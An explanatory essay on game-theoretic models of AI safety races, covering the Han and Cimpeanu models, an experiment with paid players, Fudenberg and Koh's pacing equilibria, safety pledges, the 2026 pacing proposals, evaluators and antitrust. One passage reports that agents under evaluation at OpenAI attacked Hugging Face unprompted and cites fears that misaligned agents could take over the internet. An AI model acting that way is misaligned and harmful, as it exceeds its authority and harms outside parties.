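Firms choose among three strategies. *Always Safe* firms take precautions in every round, and *Always Unsafe* firms never do. A *Conditionally Safe* firm takes precautions in the first round and then copies its rival's previous move. Han and colleagues set $c = 1$, $b = 4$, $s = 1.5$ and $B = 10{,}000$ in most of their calculations.

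### Short races

A race is short if the prize divided by the number of steps needed to win it is much larger than the market income per round. With $W = 100$, the prize is worth 100 per step and the market income is 4 per round, so firms' payoffs depend almost entirely on the prize. One unit of payoff is what each of two Safe firms gets per round from splitting the prize.

| | Rival is Always Safe | Rival is Always Unsafe |
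|---|---|---|
| **Firm is Always Safe** | 1 | 0 |
| **Firm is Always Unsafe** | $2s(1-p)$ | $s(1-p)$ |

An Unsafe firm facing a Safe one wins the whole prize instead of half, gets it $s$ times as fast, and keeps it with probability $1 - p$. Two Unsafe firms split the prize but still finish sooner. Safety is *collectively better*, meaning that two Safe firms earn more than two Unsafe ones, when $1 > s(1-p)$, or

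$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{s}.$$

Whether safety spreads is a separate matter. In a large population, a Safe newcomer is more likely to take over an Unsafe industry than the reverse if Safe is risk-dominant. Treating the rival's two strategies as equally likely gives $1 + 0 > 3s(1-p)$, or

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{3s}.$$

At $s = 1.5$, safety is collectively better once the setback probability exceeds 33%, but it spreads without outside help only above 78%. Between those values, in what Han and colleagues call the dilemma zone, imitation leads firms to be unsafe even though they would all earn more by being safe. Below 33%, unsafe development spreads and also earns the firms more.

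The tipping share shows what happens inside the zone.

| Setback probability | Unsafe against Safe | Unsafe against Unsafe | Tipping share | What imitation favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.4 | 1.2 | none | Unsafe, which also pays the racers better |
| 60% | 1.2 | 0.6 | none | Unsafe, though Safe would pay better |
| 70% | 0.9 | 0.45 | 82% | Unsafe, though Safe would pay better |
| 90% | 0.3 | 0.15 | 18% | Safe |

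At 60% the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Above 67% it becomes a stag hunt, in which an all-Safe industry would be a stable equilibrium. Even at 70%, however, if more than a few firms in that industry defected, imitation would spread Unsafe to the rest, while an all-Unsafe industry would need more than four-fifths of its firms to switch before Safe became the more successful choice. Firms that copy each other would therefore seldom be in the safe equilibrium.

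Reducing the speed advantage of cutting corners helps safety spread only a little. If cutting corners made a firm just 10% faster, safe development would be collectively better once the risk of disaster exceeded 9%, but it would spread only once that risk exceeded 70%, because even a narrow lead wins the entire prize. This result depends on the race being winner-takes-all. Firms have less reason to imitate the fastest when the prize is harder to secure by being early, as in Gan's model.

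Conditionally Safe firms do not change the outcome of the short race. They fall half a step behind an Unsafe rival in the first round and then match its speed, so they never catch up. Detection has no effect either, because an Unsafe firm caught by outsiders loses one round's income but keeps its place in the race. Han and colleagues also tested a harsher penalty, in which a caught firm loses its income for many later rounds, and the outcome was the same. To deter shortcuts in the short race, a penalty would have to put the prize at risk.

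### What counts as collectively better

The 33% threshold depends more on how payoffs are measured than the 78% one does. Han and colleagues measure payoffs per round, so a firm that finishes sooner earns more per round from the same prize. If payoffs were measured per race, two Unsafe firms would split the same prize as two Safe ones but sometimes lose it, so safety would be collectively better at any setback probability. Safety would then spread when the setback probability was above 67%.

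The comparison also counts only the racers' gains and losses. If each setback also harmed outsiders by as much as the prize is worth, safety would be better overall above an 11% chance of ruin, rather than 33%, but it would still not spread among firms until that chance reached 78%. Han and colleagues call the low-risk region the "innovation zone" and warn that regulation there would destroy value. If the harm to outsiders were large enough, much of that region would belong to the dilemma zone instead.

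They do examine shared risk, but in their version a setback harms the rival in the race and nobody else. Sharing the risk this way changes nothing in a short race, because a Safe firm that is losing to an Unsafe one has almost nothing left for a setback to take away.

### Long races

If the prize is a million steps away, it adds almost nothing to what a firm earns per round, and firms compete for market income instead. With no detection and before any setback, a Safe firm facing an Unsafe one earns 0.6 per round, while the Unsafe firm earns 2.4. Two Safe firms earn 1 each and two Unsafe firms earn 2 each, so the Unsafe pair does better unless the setback probability exceeds 50%.

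Always Safe spreads against Always Unsafe when the risk from unsafe development is above 64%. Conditionally Safe needs a risk of only 25%, because it falls behind in the first round and then matches its rival for the rest of a very long race. Between 25% and 50%, safe development can take over even though firms would earn more by developing unsafely. Han and colleagues conclude that policymakers may need to encourage risk-taking in this range.

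That advice depends on a questionable detail in the payoff formulas. A Conditionally Safe firm facing an Always Unsafe rival carries no setback risk, even though it plays Unsafe from the second round on. If it carried the same risk as its rival, Conditional Safety would spread only when that risk exceeded 50%. Safety becomes collectively better at the same threshold, so there would be no excess caution to correct. Even if there were, the benefit of correcting it would have to outweigh any harm to outsiders, which the calculation omits.

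Detection is far more useful here than in a short race because it takes away the income firms are competing for. If outsiders discover half of all shortcuts, Always Safe spreads even when there is no risk of a setback, partly because a Safe firm gets the whole market in each round its rival is caught. If a caught firm loses its income for a large part of the remaining race, the result is the same as if outsiders discovered every shortcut.

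Whether AI developers are in a short or a long race depends partly on what they believe. A company that expects to earn subscription revenue for decades has a reason to protect its reputation in every round, while one that expects a decisive breakthrough within a few years does not. The journal version of the paper, *To Regulate or Not* (2020), points out that belief in a race for supremacy can create one.

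### More firms and unequal connections

Adding competitors makes it harder for safety to spread in a short race. With $N$ teams in each race, the second threshold becomes

$$p > 1 - \frac{1}{N H_N s}, \quad \text{where } H_N = 1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{N}.$$

At $s = 1.5$, the second threshold rises from 78% with two teams to 88% with three, 94% with five and 98% with ten. One Unsafe team is enough to take the prize from all the Safe ones, and a larger group is more likely to contain one. The first threshold stays at 33%, so the dilemma zone widens by the full increase. This result agrees with most of Armstrong and colleagues' results on team numbers but contradicts Polborn's earlier model.

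When more firms compete in a long race, they split the same market, but each still pays the full cost of precautions. If the market is worth 6 per round and safety costs each firm 1, two Safe firms each net 2 per round, while five each net 0.2, close to breaking even.

The models so far assume that every firm is equally likely to meet every other. *Artificial intelligence development races in heterogeneous settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2022) instead places firms on networks, where each firm races against its neighbours and copies only them. It leaves out the Conditionally Safe strategy. The results barely change on a grid where every firm has four or eight neighbours. On *scale-free* networks, where a few hubs have very many links and most firms have few, unsafe development becomes much rarer in short races, and the dilemma zone shrinks but does not disappear.

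A likely reason is that a hub ends up racing against firms that have copied it. Its payoff is the sum of many races, so it tends to earn more than its neighbours, which leads them to adopt its practices. An Unsafe hub therefore earns less once its rivals become Unsafe too, and in the dilemma zone it would do better as a Safe hub among Safe rivals. Cimpeanu and colleagues also forced the best-connected firms to always be Safe, and many of the others followed. In long races, one such firm among a thousand was usually enough to make the whole population Safe, including when the racers would have earned more by taking risks.

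The evidence that regulators or campaigners should concentrate on the largest developers is weak. When Cimpeanu and colleagues divided each firm's payoff by its number of links, which would be appropriate if competing in each extra market required extra resources, the advantage of scale-free networks disappeared. Their networks also have about a thousand members, whereas the few frontier developers all compete for much the same customers. This makes frontier developers more like the fully connected population that Han and colleagues started from. Han and colleagues later added sanctions and voluntary commitments to that model.

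### An experiment with paid participants

Fernández Domingos and Han also had people play the two-player race they had modeled, described earlier, for money, and reported the results in July 2026. They recruited 471 people online and included 338 in the main analysis. Each participant played as a company against one opponent. A Safe choice moved a player one step forward and an Unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Players could see each other's previous choices, progress and accumulated risk. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

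The player who was ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each. A winner or tied player could then lose everything to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which that player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. With a 60% maximum, a player who chose Unsafe in half the rounds faced a 30% risk.

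Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses before collecting data. They expected participants to choose Unsafe less often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%, and they expected people's general attitude to risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, to predict how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 56% of the time in both groups, and their choice of gamble did not predict how often they did so.

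The researchers added the 10% group after seeing how the first participants behaved. Its members chose Unsafe 64% of the time, a difference that just reaches statistical significance. But 69% of them were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group and 43% in the 90% group, and the difference is no longer significant after adjusting for nationality, age, sex and risk attitude. The experiment therefore offers little evidence that a larger private risk made people more careful.

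The results that give the paper its title are all exploratory, because Fernández Domingos and Han looked for them after the registered hypotheses had failed. They fitted a logistic regression to 2,888 decisions to estimate how each circumstance changes the odds of an Unsafe choice (the probability of Unsafe divided by the probability of Safe). The main coefficients in their fullest version are:

| Circumstance | Coefficient | Odds multiplied by | p-value |
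|---|---|---|---|
| Rival chose Unsafe in the previous round | 0.607 | 1.83 | 0.002 |
| Each step ahead, if both had just chosen Safe | −0.296 | 0.74 | 0.048 |
| Adjustment to the effect of each step ahead, if the player had just chosen Unsafe | 0.466 | 1.59 | 0.011 |
| Player chose Unsafe in the first round | 0.217 | 1.24 | between 0.05 and 0.1 |

The coefficient of 0.607 corresponds to an *odds ratio* of $e^{0.607}$, or about 1.83. A participant who would otherwise have been 50% likely to choose Unsafe was about 65% likely to do so after seeing the rival choose it. This estimate applies to someone who had just chosen Safe and whose lead was average for the sample. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is wide, at roughly 1.3 to 2.7.

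The effect of race position is harder to interpret. After a round in which both players had chosen Safe, each step of lead cut the odds of Unsafe by about a quarter, so players who were behind were more likely to choose Unsafe. After a round in which the player had chosen Unsafe and the rival Safe, each step of lead raised the odds by about 19% (the two coefficients add up to 0.170), so leaders who had got ahead by choosing Unsafe tended, if anything, to choose it again. The first effect also loses significance (p = 0.113) if the regression leaves out what the player did in the first round. The title's claim that falling behind drives unsafe development is stronger than these results support.

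The response to the rival's last move is more robust, but it also depends on the method. In the registered analysis, which used a regression that gives each pair its own baseline rate of Unsafe play, the coefficient falls to 0.282 (an odds ratio of 1.33) and narrowly misses significance (p = 0.057). Two people who both like to take risks will often choose Unsafe one after the other without reacting to each other, and the simpler regression may count some of that as a reaction. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their coefficients are associations and do not isolate the effect of one round's choice on the next.

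### From participants to companies

The experiment did not test whether people copy what succeeds, because each participant played one race against one opponent and never learned how other pairs had fared. It does provide evidence on conditional play, the other part of the theory. Its results there fit a large body of research showing that many people in repeated prisoner's dilemmas also answer their opponent's last move in kind.

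Fernández Domingos and Han fitted an imitation model to their data and found that weak imitation ($\beta = 0.01$) fit best. At that value, a firm that sees another earning 50 points more copies it only 62% of the time. With strong imitation ($\beta = 2$), the model predicts almost no Unsafe play when the maximum risk is 90%, but participants chose Unsafe more than half the time. People have little chance to learn in a single short race, so the theory could still hold for firms that watch each other for years. But the thresholds in Han and colleagues' model have no experimental support yet.

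Companies also differ from people playing for a £2 prize. They have boards, lawyers and safety staff who can object to a decision, and they can talk to each other. This might make them more careful, though investors and the billions at stake might make them less so. A more important difference is that participants learned after every round whether their opponent had been safe, while developers see little of their rivals' safety work. They do see release dates and benchmark scores, so they can easily speed up when a rival does but have trouble reciprocating its care. If developers reciprocate as participants seemed to in the experiment, poor visibility probably favours unsafe development.

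Poor visibility also affects imitation, which is a reasonable guide to frequent, visible failures but a poor one to rare catastrophes. The model assumes that firms compare average payoffs that already include the risk of a setback, but firms that copy success see only what has happened so far. If cutting corners ruins one company in a hundred, the other 99 look like examples to follow, and imitators will learn about the danger only after many companies have taken the risk.

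The biggest obstacle to applying the experiment to AI is that its setbacks were private. Whoever took the risk also bore the loss, so participants had a selfish reason to be careful. If part of the loss falls on the public, a company that cares only about profit has less reason to be careful than the participants did, and even they chose Unsafe more than half the time. Some people would hold back more if they could hurt others, but an experiment with purely private losses cannot measure that. Losing the race also protected participants, because only winners and tied players could suffer a setback. When the maximum risk was 90%, deliberately staying half a step behind an Unsafe opponent was a sensible strategy. A company that lets a reckless rival go first is still exposed to a disaster that harms everyone.

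## Can rivals hold each other to a safe pace without a regulator?

Participants in the race experiment tended to respond to an unsafe move with one of their own. A firm that expects this response has a reason not to make the first unsafe move if it would lose more in the race that follows than it would gain from a head start. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, works out when that holds for two profit-maximising firms. Firms in this model can pause, resume and change speed at any moment, unlike in Fudenberg and Koh's other model, *Racing to Ruin*, where a firm that stops can never start again.

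### A safety threshold that moves

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (pausing) and 1 (racing), and its capability is the sum of its past progress. Safety research and public institutions can cope with capabilities up to a threshold, which rises at a fixed speed $g$ between 0 and 1. The firms face no danger while the more capable one is at or below the threshold. If it goes above, both risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. The risk depends on how far above the threshold that firm is, so pausing doesn't end the danger until the threshold catches up.

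Until a disaster happens, a firm with capability $A_i$ and a rival with capability $A_j$ earns profits at the rate

$$e^{\alpha A_i - \beta A_j}.$$

The parameter $\alpha$ measures how much a firm's own progress raises its profits, and $\beta$ measures how much its rival's progress lowers them. Since $\alpha$ is larger than $\beta$, both firms' profits grow when they advance together.

Suppose the firms are level at the threshold. If they pace, meaning they advance at speed $g$, their profits grow at rate $g(\alpha - \beta)$ with no risk. If they race, their profits grow at rate $\alpha - \beta$, but they face a *hazard*, the chance of disaster per unit of time. Both firms are better off pacing if the hazard exceeds the extra growth from racing, $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$.

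A firm that slows down alone gives up more than it would if its rival slowed down too. Its progress falls behind by $1-g$ per unit of time, so it loses $(1-g)\alpha$ in growth, while its rival's progress still hurts it as much as before. Slowing down also reduces the danger only while the firm is ahead, because the leader determines the risk. Against a rival that always races, slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard exceeds $(1-g)\alpha$.

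These two quantities divide the possible outcomes into three regions. The last column uses $\alpha = 2$, $\beta = 1$ and $g = 0.5$.

| Effective hazard | What can be an equilibrium | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Below $(1-g)(\alpha-\beta)$ | Racing only | Below 0.5 |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing | 0.5 to 1 |
| Above $(1-g)\alpha$ | Pacing, but not racing whatever the firms' positions | Above 1 |

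The true hazard may grow with distance. The *effective hazard* is the constant hazard that would give racing from the threshold the same value.

### Two equilibria at the same level of risk

Take a constant hazard of 0.9 and let firms discount future profits at a rate of $r = 3$. The unit of time is arbitrary. If it is ten years, racing adds 20% a year to a firm's own profits, a racing rival takes off 10%, firms discount the future at 30% a year, and the hazard above the threshold is 9% a year. Per unit of initial profit, the two paths are worth

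$$\text{Pacing: } \frac{1}{r - g(\alpha-\beta)} = \frac{1}{3 - 0.5} = 0.40$$

$$\text{Racing: } \frac{1}{r - (\alpha-\beta) + 0.9} = \frac{1}{3 - 1 + 0.9} \approx 0.345$$

Each firm would gain about 16% if both paced instead of racing, yet both outcomes are equilibria. Suppose one firm is at the threshold with a lead of 0.1, or a year of racing if the unit is ten years. It could slow to the threshold's speed and let its rival draw level two years later. Racing all along would be worth 0.345 to the leader. Slowing down would be worth 0.370 if the rival then paced as well, but 0.340 if the rival kept racing and the leader had to join in. Whether the leader should slow down therefore depends on what it expects its rival to do after drawing level.

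Faster safety research makes restraint easier. At $g = 0.8$ the cutoffs fall to 0.2 and 0.4. A hazard of 0.9 is well above both, so pacing is an equilibrium and racing from every position is not. The improvement is smaller if the hazard is negligible just above the threshold and grows gradually, because faster safety research then also makes racing less dangerous.

The lower cutoff also gives a rough idea of how much danger firms must see in racing before pacing can hold. If an industry-wide slowdown would take ten percentage points off each firm's annual profit growth, the hazard from racing must be above 10% a year. Amodei and Musk have each mentioned a 20% chance of catastrophe, which comes to about 4.5% a year if spread evenly over five years, so they would race if they cared only about profit. But the model counts only lost profits, and executives who also want to avoid dying or killing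 other people would give up more profit growth to reduce the risk.

### The threat that sustains restraint

The simplest way to sustain pacing is a *grim trigger*, in which each firm paces until the other races, then races forever. In the example, a firm that breaks away and is seen at once gets a future worth 0.345 instead of 0.40. When the hazard is below the upper cutoff, the threat is credible because racing is the best reply to a rival that races. It is also the harshest credible threat in that range, and it can sustain permanent pacing whenever both firms prefer mutual pacing to mutual racing.

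Carrying out the threat would be terrible for both firms, because one unit of time at a hazard of 0.9 means a 59% chance of disaster. A false alarm would also start the same race as a real betrayal. Askell and colleagues point out that some forgiveness can keep an error or a misreading from leading both sides into distrust. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* includes a milder response, which works under the same conditions as the threat if firms see each other's progress immediately. The firm left behind races only until it catches up, then both pause until safety catches up too and return to the safe pace. The firm that broke away loses its lead, so it has taken a risk for little gain.

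This milder arrangement has limits that matter in a real industry. With the example's numbers, a leader at the threshold will let its rival catch up only if its lead is below about 0.29, or just under three years of racing. A leader further ahead does better by keeping its lead and accepting the risk. Pacing must also start early. If two level firms are already more than 0.06 above the threshold (about seven months of progress at full speed), they would rather carry on than wait the roughly 15 months it would take safety to catch up, because they would lose growth and remain in danger throughout the wait.

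The arrangement that suits the firms best may not be safe either. If profits from a firm's own progress grow fast enough ($\alpha > r + \lambda$, where $\lambda$ is a constant hazard), two firms in the middle region can both earn more by taking turns to develop above the threshold than by pacing along it. This can't happen with the example's numbers, but it might in a fast-growing industry with patient investors.

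### Hidden progress

A firm can respond to a rival's racing only after it learns of it. In an extension of the model, each firm learns of the other's progress when the other releases an AI system, after a lag $L$. A firm that secretly races gains a lead of $(1-g)L$ before its rival reacts. If both race from then on, it keeps that lead and the extra profits until a disaster occurs. The longest lag at which pacing can be sustained depends on the hazard.

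| Hazard | Value of open racing (pacing is worth 0.40) | Longest lag | If the unit is ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.385 | 0.09 | 0.9 years |
| 0.7 | 0.370 | 0.20 | 2.0 years |
| 0.8 | 0.357 | 0.35 | 3.5 years |
| 0.9 | 0.345 | 0.61 | 6.1 years |
| 1.0 | 0.333 | no limit | no limit |

The six-year limit on the lag shrinks in proportion as the industry speeds up. If profits, risks and discounting all moved ten times as fast, pacing would survive a lag of about seven months at a hazard of 0.9 and only one month at 0.6. A developer that used its best model internally for half a year before releasing it could then make restraint impossible in much of the middle region. Above the upper cutoff, pacing survives any lag, but two level firms can also be in equilibrium when both race. This is true however high the hazard, because neither firm can reduce the danger by slowing down alone.

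The extension probably understates the problem, because it assumes that internal models do no harm before release. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was evaluating attacked the AI company Hugging Face without being asked to. Hidden progress can therefore endanger outsiders before a rival knows there is anything to respond to.

These results are consistent with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that teams take more risks when they know each other's capabilities, because those teams choose a safety level only once and cannot respond to each other afterwards. When firms keep choosing, they can respond to news of a rival's progress, and a firm that expects this response has less to gain by breaking away. The value of openness therefore depends on how much of the race is left. Askell and colleagues warn that very rapid progress could make AI development resemble a one-shot game, in which firms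 have no later retaliation to fear. If developers came to believe that the next model would decide the race, they might abandon restraint when the public most needed it.

### Pledges with penalties

Retaliating by racing hurts everyone, so a penalty that falls only on the firm that cheats would be better. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) adds such a penalty to the short race described earlier, in which developers compete in pairs for a large prize and copy whoever does well. Before racing, two firms can commit to playing Safe in every round, but the commitment takes effect only if both agree. If a firm then plays Unsafe, either its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down. A rival that does this also loses some speed itself. Firms that refuse to commit face no penalty.

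This produces five strategies:

- **Enforcers** commit, play Safe with a partner that also commits, and punish it if it cheats. With anyone else they play Unsafe.
- **Free riders** do the same but never punish.
- **Cheats** commit and then play Unsafe.
- **Open risk-takers** refuse to commit and play Unsafe.
- **Unconditionally safe firms** refuse to commit but play Safe anyway.

When the risk of a setback is low, firms that openly take risks dominate. Enforcers dominate in the lower part of the dilemma zone, where safety is collectively better but does not spread on its own. When the risk is high, unconditionally safe firms dominate.

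Enforcers succeed because they never play Safe against a rival that has openly refused to. If two Safe firms earn 1 each, two Unsafe firms earn $s(1-p)$ each, where $s$ is the speed of an Unsafe firm and $p$ is the probability of a setback. An enforcer and an open risk-taker also earn $s(1-p)$ each when they meet, while two enforcers earn 1 each. Ignoring the small cost of committing, enforcers therefore earn more than open risk-takers whenever $1 > s(1-p)$, which at $s = 1.5$ means a setback probability above 33%. Safety becomes collectively better at the same threshold, but without commitments it spreads only when the setback probability exceeds 78%.

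Cheats are harder to deal with. In the main calculations, a penalty cuts a cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5. If punishing slows the enforcer by 0.3, the enforcer continues at 0.7 and wins the race. If it slows the enforcer by 1, the enforcer stops and the cheat wins at 0.5. Cheats can then survive in the population. An outside institution avoids this problem because it isn't racing, and Han and colleagues find similar results when an institution imposes the penalty. When they halve the penalty, which leaves a cheat as fast as a Safe firm, unsafe play in the dilemma zone becomes more common.

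Han and colleagues prefer such commitments to penalties for all unsafe development, because a regulator may not know early on how dangerous a technology is. If the danger is small, firms can decline to commit and carry on without punishment. As before, the model leaves out harm to the public, so a firm that openly takes risks goes unpunished even if it endangers outsiders.

The penalty is also hard to apply in practice. A developer cannot directly slow a competitor's research. Han and colleagues suggest damaging a violator's public reputation, and they expect legal contracts to make firms keep their promises. Either would require someone to detect the violation quickly, which they assume in their model. They also leave commitments among more than two firms to future work. If one firm in an industry of five refused to commit, the other four would have to choose between racing too and letting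 the risk-taker win.

### What makes a firm willing to cooperate

Askell and colleagues list five things that make cooperation on safety more attractive. One is *high trust*, meaning confidence that others will cooperate. The other four concern payoffs, and each reduces the confidence a firm needs before it will play Safe. In the two-firm example from the beginning, with a penalty for speed of $k = 1.2$, a firm had to be 80% sure its rival would play Safe. Changing one payoff at a time by half a unit has the following effects.

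| Factor | Payoff that changes | From | To | Confidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared upside | Both play Safe | 4 | 4.5 | 53% |
| Low exposure | Safe against a Fast rival | 0 | 0.5 | 60% |
| Low advantage | Fast against a Safe rival | 3.8 | 3.3 | 53% |
| Shared downside | Both play Fast | 0.8 | 0.3 | 60% |

The first and third changes help more here because a firm that needs to be 80% confident its rival will cooperate gives most weight to what happens if the rival does. Where firms already cooperate when they are less than 50% confident, protecting a careful firm from being left behind helps more.

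Askell and colleagues note that a firm dealing repeatedly with a rival has more reason to cooperate if its cooperation makes the rival more likely to cooperate and its defection makes the rival more likely to defect. Trust can then build on itself or collapse. They suggest increasing openness in small steps, so that neither side gains much by cheating at any one step. Developers can also work together on shared safety problems, so that each needs fewer resources to be careful.

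In 2018, OpenAI tried to ease the pressure on a careful leader by promising that if a safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start helping it. A leader that believed this would have less reason to fear being overtaken. However, the promise applies only to a project that OpenAI considers safety-conscious, and each rival may believe that it alone qualifies.

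### The pacing proposals of 2026

Developers began publicly discussing a collective slowdown in the summer of 2026. Quartz (2026) reported in June that Anthropic had called for a mechanism that would let leading developers and governments jointly slow or temporarily pause frontier development. In July, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a statement urging the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed for pacing. The signatories wanted to make a slowdown possible but could not commit their employers to one.

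In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI had become much better since about that summer at building the next generation of AI, and the attack on Hugging Face had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable group could take over the entire internet. He used "pacing" to mean continuing development while taking enough time to make models safe and have outside evaluators confirm it. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

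Amodei's plan has three steps. First, each frontier developer gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Developers in democratic countries then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Finally, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step whatever its rivals did. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the access would be permanent.

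Rivals gave the proposal limited support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Sam Altman agreed on the need for pacing and said that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Musk endorsed Amodei's argument, and *Cooperating against Catastrophe* names Hassabis as another supporter. Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had endorsed the whole plan. Altman's promise resembles the conditional cooperation in the models, in which one firm visibly commits itself and another follows. However, while both firms agreed to be monitored, neither set a limit on its speed. Breaking a promise made in a social media post also carries no penalty beyond embarrassment.

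Musk replied that research was unlikely to slow down but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. In Fudenberg and Koh's terms, this would lengthen the lag between internal and public models. Each firm would build up a lead that its rivals could not see, and their fear of that lead would give them a reason to race. Delaying releases can protect the public from a dangerous product, but it helps to sustain restraint only if rivals can also see one another's internal progress.

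By the end of 2026, the pledges had given evaluators some access but had not led to an agreed pace. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators and that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, an agreement between the US government and AI companies, had advocated similar steps across the industry. It is unclear whether OpenAI had admitted evaluators by December. Amodei also proposed legislation that would require embedded evaluators and risk assessments, and would set speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. Anthropic would follow some of these principles voluntarily in the meantime. In September he had already called on governments to require other frontier companies to admit evaluators, so he does not seem to have expected example and mutual pressure alone to be enough.

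### Can rivals verify a slowdown?

Embedded evaluators address the problem that the lag creates because they can see a model during training, months before its release, and tell whether a developer is keeping its promises. In The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei says they can check a company's practices "at the level of nuts and bolts" and compares them to the supervisors who sometimes work inside banks. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* likewise concludes that firms can benefit from committing to reveal internal progress, and mentions METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, as a possible evaluator.

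The threat of retaliation works only if rivals learn of a breach, though. An evaluator that reports only to the company's management may improve safety there, but it does nothing to shorten the lag before rivals find out. Developers have good reasons to limit what evaluators pass on, since details of a training run could help competitors or thieves. The evaluator could publish a narrow verdict, such as whether the company has stayed within an agreed limit, and keep the rest confidential. Rivals would then have to trust the evaluator's competence and independence instead of each other's word.

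Knowing what to verify is a harder problem. In the model, both firms know exactly where the safety threshold is and how fast it moves, but nobody can measure these for real AI systems. Two honest evaluators could agree on how quickly a company is progressing and still disagree about whether safety research is keeping up. Askell and colleagues warn that if an agreement on responsible development is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping and breaking it. A firm could then drift above the safe pace without giving its rivals a clear reason to respond, or rivals could retaliate against a firm that believed it was complying. Limits on something countable, such as the computing power used in training, would be easier to check, but it would be only a rough measure of the danger.

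Evaluators also cannot report on a company that refuses them entry. The other companies may be able to ignore it for a while if it is far behind, but if it is close to the frontier, they have much the same fear as before. For foreign rivals, Amodei proposes combining diplomacy with restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, which would keep Chinese developers further behind while democratic countries slow down.

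### Would antitrust law allow it?

Antitrust law forbids many agreements between competitors to limit what they offer, and an agreement among AI developers to delay better models could be one of them. Good intentions are a weak defence in the United States. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended as protecting public safety. Amodei concedes that some of the most useful forms of coordination are "legally challenging" and need government support.

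The courts' suspicion is reasonable. Fudenberg and Koh assume that progress by both firms raises the profits of both ($\alpha > \beta$), so the firms in their model want to slow down only because of the danger. If each firm's progress mostly took customers from the other ($\beta > \alpha$), both would profit from a mutual slowdown even if AI were perfectly safe. A court or regulator could have trouble telling which case applied to a given agreement.

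One reply is that firms do not always need an agreement to pace themselves. In the models, each firm watches its rival and decides how to respond on its own, and antitrust law is generally more lenient towards parallel conduct than towards a deal. A company can also let in outside evaluators, publish its safety policy or delay its own model without consulting anyone. But firms need to know how their rivals will respond, and a public offer to slow down if competitors do the same begins to look like an invitation to make a deal.

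A second reply, from Askell and colleagues, is that firms that agree on a minimum level of safety can still compete on research, price and quality. They can also share safety research if they do so in a way that promotes competition and complies with antitrust law. This reply seems sound for common tests or joint work on security. It is less convincing for a limit on the rate of progress, which restricts competition in what customers pay for.

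The penalties proposed by Han and colleagues face the same obstacle. They argue that ordinary legal contracts could enforce safety commitments, but a contract that penalises a competitor for moving too fast might be illegal. A government could exempt such contracts, but it would have to decide which ones deserve exemption. Without an exemption, developers can probably go no further than openness, shared standards and individual restraint, because a binding limit on pace would need the state's permission even if firms enforced it themselves.

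### Does pacing protect the firms already in front?

Critics of the proposals, including the writer Cory Doctorow and the investor Ben Horowitz, have warned that government intervention could mainly protect incumbent firms and their profits. The timing of Anthropic's appeals has fed this suspicion. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that the company had reportedly filed for a stock market listing, at a valuation near $1 trillion, only days before its June proposal. Han and colleagues also cite the concern that heavy regulation hurts start-ups and leaves a few large companies in control.

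Self-enforcing restraint works only if firms expect to profit from it, so any company that could sustain pacing without a regulator would have a financial reason to support it. A company's support is therefore poor evidence that the proposed pace is right for the public, although the commercial motive does not show that the danger is invented. Customers lose useful products during a slowdown, and the model does not include that loss.

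Whether pacing protects the leader depends on which developers it slows. In Fudenberg and Koh's pacing equilibrium, the leader holds back while the follower races to catch up, so the leader gives up its advantage. A rule that slowed every developer by the same proportion would preserve the leader's position, and one that required each developer to host a team of evaluators would burden the smallest most. Amodei's evaluator proposal applies only to frontier companies, which partly answers the objection that pacing protects the leader.

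If smaller developers are free to move fast, one of them could reach the frontier. The model does not show what would happen then, because it has only two firms and no entry. Each incumbent can threaten to race if the other does, but a newcomer that has never shared in the gains from pacing may have little to lose from a race. The incumbents would have to offer it enough of those gains to make restraint worthwhile, and do the same for every later entrant.

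## When do customers, insurers and courts make safety profitable?

Rivals can do little about a developer's safety shortcuts except race, but other parties can penalize the developer directly. Customers can leave, insurers can charge more or refuse cover, and courts can award damages. Each of these responses increases $k$, the penalty for speed in the two-firm example, by an amount that depends largely on who is harmed.

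### Harms that buyers notice

Suppose a model has two flaws, each of which does $10 million of damage a year and would cost $1 million to fix. One makes a customer-service chatbot give wrong answers, and the business that bought the chatbot pays for the refunds. The business would pay up to $10 million more a year for a model without the flaw, so the developer has good reason to fix it. The other flaw lets fraudsters use the model to write convincing emails to strangers. The victims are not the developer's customers, so nobody offers to pay for the fix. If the fix also makes the model refuse some legitimate requests, buyers may even pay less for it.

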